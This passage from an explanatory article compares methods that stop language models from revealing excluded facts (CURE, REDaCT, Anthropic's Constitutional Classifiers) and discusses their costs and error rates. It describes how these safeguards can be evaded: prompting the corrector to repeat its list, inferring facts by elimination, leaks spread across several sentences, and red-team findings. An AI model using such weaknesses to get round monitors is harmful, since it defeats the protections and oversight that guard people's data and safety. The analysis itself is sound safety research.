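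On multiple-choice questions, CURE reduced the score of a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model from 62.5% to 0.1% on WMDP biology, from 41.8% to 3.2% on cybersecurity and from 44.1% to 0.5% on chemistry. The model's MMLU score stayed at about 54.5%. In another test, excluding economics, physics and law did not change the scores on econometrics, mathematics and jurisprudence. CURE was less reliable with a Qwen2.5 model, which still answered 12% of the law questions correctly. On most of the excluded subjects, between 12% and 25% of that model's replies were not one of the listed options.

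The WMDP scores are weak evidence that a whole field of hazardous knowledge can be protected, because Kim and colleagues used the test's own questions and answers as the data to exclude. A developer can't list every dangerous fact in biology. A model that scores far below the 25% expected from guessing can also reveal the right answer by elimination, as with RULE.

Answering the TOFU questions took 1.32 times as long with CURE and 1.38 times as long with ECO. CURE should add less time in ordinary use, where few drafts need rewriting. However, the user can't see any of the answer until the corrector has checked the finished draft.

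### Weaknesses of the exclusion list

CURE's list states every excluded fact in plain language, so anyone who obtains the list can read the facts without questioning the model. The operator can't hash the entries, as a Bloom filter does, because the search and the corrector both need readable text. A company that receives a deletion request would therefore have to keep the information to stop the model from revealing it. The corrector also reads the excluded facts alongside the user's question, so a carefully worded question might get it to repeat them, though Kim and colleagues report no test of this.

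The search can also miss the right entry. BM25 found it among the top five 98.62% of the time, so even a perfect corrector would miss about 14 leaks in every 1,000. The number is probably higher in practice, because the model in this test had learned TOFU's answers almost word for word. Its drafts shared many words with the list, which made the right entry easier to find.

The model might answer the indirect question by saying that the man spent his life designing bridges. The question and draft share almost no words with the entry about a civil engineer, so the search might return entries about the author's birthplace or genre instead. Searching by meaning should help. It found the right entry 99.08% of the time, which is hardly better than matching words, but the test contained few answers that would show the difference.

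### Whether to invent, refuse or omit

Once a system has found a leak, it has to replace the answer. CURE's examples replace the true fact with an invented one. The rewritten answer to the direct question makes Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father a renowned artist, while the rewritten answer to the indirect question makes him a chef. A user who asked both questions would see that at least one answer was false.

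| Response | Is it honest? | What the user can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a replacement | No, and the user has no way to tell | Little from one answer, but several answers may contradict each other |
| Say "I don't know" | Not if the model holds the fact | Little, if the system responds this way to every question on the topic |
| Refuse openly | Yes | That the topic is protected |
| Leave the detail out | Yes, though the answer is incomplete | Usually nothing, unless the user asked for that detail |

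Like AltPO, CURE could harm real people by inventing an illness or a criminal conviction for them. CURE does not need invented answers, since a developer could train the corrector on refusals or omissions instead.

Omission works well when the excluded detail is incidental, such as a line about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's family in a long profile of her. If the user asked only for that detail, omission leaves nothing to say, and an open refusal is the most honest choice. But the system has to refuse in the right cases. CURE's corrector treats a draft as a leak only if it agrees with the exclusion list, so a wrong answer passes. If the operator replaced each rewrite with a refusal, only drafts that gave Hsiao's true profession would trigger one. Users could then find her profession by elimination, as they can with a string filter that blocks only the true statement.

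### Leaks in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can disclose an excluded fact to anyone who can read it, even if the final answer doesn't.

Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, describe a system that checks both. They tested it on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with written reasoning. The system works in five steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, which the system does not yet show to the user.
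2. A small classifier checks the reasoning one sentence at a time. It also reads the question and up to two earlier sentences, so that it can tell whom "he" refers to.
3. At the first sentence that leaks, the program cuts the reasoning and discards everything after that point.
4. It adds 16 trained vectors, similar to SPUL's, where the leak began, and the model continues from there.
5. The program checks the new text and repeats the process up to three times if necessary. It then checks the final answer in the same way.

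The vectors should lead the model to end its reasoning and decline to answer. Maccoby and Wang train them with the loss

L = L_idk + max(0, 5 − L_forget) + max(0, L_retain − 1)

Each L on the right is the ordinary training loss for one possible continuation, so a high value means the continuation is unlikely. The L_idk term makes a refusal more likely. The L_forget term makes the original leaking text less likely but has no effect once that text's loss reaches 5, much as NPO's effect weakens as the text becomes less likely. The L_retain term discourages gibberish by keeping normal reasoning about other authors fairly likely. It has no effect once its loss is below 1, so that unrelated text doesn't become more likely than the refusal.

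These results are for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had to avoid 20 authors. Its utility was 0.787 before any protection. R²MU is RMU adapted for reasoning models.

| Method | Answers that leaked | Utility | Answers that did not leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 81.0% | 0.770 | 95% invented facts |
| "I don't know" training | 83.5% | 0.660 | 42% refused, 39% invented facts, 18% were gibberish |
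| R²MU | 0% | 0.549 | 99% were gibberish |
| REDaCT | 0% | 0.786 | All refused |

A language model also rated how much of the excluded information remained in the reasoning. REDaCT scored 0.983, where 1 means none remained. Responses to questions about the excluded authors took 5.9% longer, a small increase because the new text was usually a short refusal. Responses to other questions took 0.8% longer.

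Maccoby and Wang took the examples for training the vectors from the same 400 questions they used in this test, so the perfect score shows little about new questions. They therefore had another model write indirect questions, each combining about three of the originals. The unprotected model leaked on all of these, and with REDaCT no final answer leaked. Kim and colleagues' indirect questions made the unprotected model leak only 15.6% of the time, so the two sets must differ greatly. Maccoby and Wang's questions probably identify the author much more clearly, so REDaCT's result doesn't show that it would catch the question about an unnamed Taiwanese author.

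Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that their detector may miss a leak spread over several sentences, none of which reveals the fact on its own. REDaCT also needs a newly trained detector and new vectors for each set of excluded facts, while CURE needs only a new entry in its list. But REDaCT doesn't need to read from a readable list of secrets every time it answers.

The R-TOFU benchmark's original scoring would have hidden REDaCT's main advantage. It gave reasoning a higher score the less it resembled the original reasoning, so R²MU's strings of punctuation scored higher than REDaCT's coherent text on 96.2% of the questions. Maccoby and Wang replaced that score with one based only on a language model's judgement.

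### When leaks are rare

Half of a test set may consist of leaks, but in ordinary use leaks may be very rare. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers and 100 of them leak. A detector with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce these results:

- It catches 0.95 × 100 = 95 leaks.
- It misses 5.
- It flags 0.001 × 999,900, or about 1,000, harmless answers.

Suppose 100 of a million draft answers leak, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 1,000 clean answers, a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 95 / (95 + 1,000), or about 9%. If only 10 answers leaked, precision would be below 1% at the same error rates. With 100 leaks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the alarms to be correct.

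A small test can't establish a rate that low. REDaCT's detector raised at most one false alarm in each of its tests. But a detector that raises none on 400 harmless answers could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.75% (at the 95% confidence level), or 7,500 per million harmless answers.

Frequent false alarms are another reason not to replace a flagged draft with invented facts. If the system refuses, about 1,000 people don't get an answer to a harmless question. If it invents a replacement, some of them may get a false answer even though the draft was correct.

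A second, more accurate check can remove many false alarms. Suppose it confirms 98% of the real leaks and 10% of the harmless answers that the first check flags. The system would then flag about 93 leaks and 100 harmless answers, so nearly half of its alarms would be correct. The second check can't recover the five leaks that the first one missed, so the first check should have high recall even if it raises many false alarms.

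### Anthropic's deployed classifiers

Anthropic uses two checks in this way to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and running the model took 23.7% more compute.

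*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses less compute than the earlier version, which had one classifier for the question and another for the answer alone. The new system judges the answer together with the question, because an answer may look harmless by itself. Similarly, "He is a civil engineer" discloses a private fact only if the question shows who "he" is.

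The first check is a linear probe, which costs little because it reads hidden states the model has already computed. It monitors all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning a smaller Claude model. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation.

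The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their own systems, a version of the older design flagged 0.073% of real traffic, and two intermediate designs flagged less than the final one. The 0.05% includes any requests the system was right to block, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It also doesn't measure how many harmful answers got through in ordinary use. Testers who tried to defeat the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

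Later figures show how much the error rate depends on what the developer chooses to block. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions from reaching the model and passed them to a less capable one, Opus 5, instead of refusing them. The user still gets an answer, but this protects a fact only if the weaker model doesn't contain it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new version of the classifier reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The new version still blocks some material that is very likely harmless, as a safety margin, and the company doesn't say how much harmful material the classifier misses.

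Anthropic has also added a check in which the model assesses the safety of its own conversation after the user has received the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5 the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for automatic refusals, but the check also gives each conversation a priority score, so reviewers can start with the most serious. It can reveal a pattern of misuse, but it can't prevent a leak because the user has already seen the answer.

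These error rates apply only when the classifier is on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled both blocking and logging for contractors' conversations. Without the logs, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find the conversations. It then scanned them with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.
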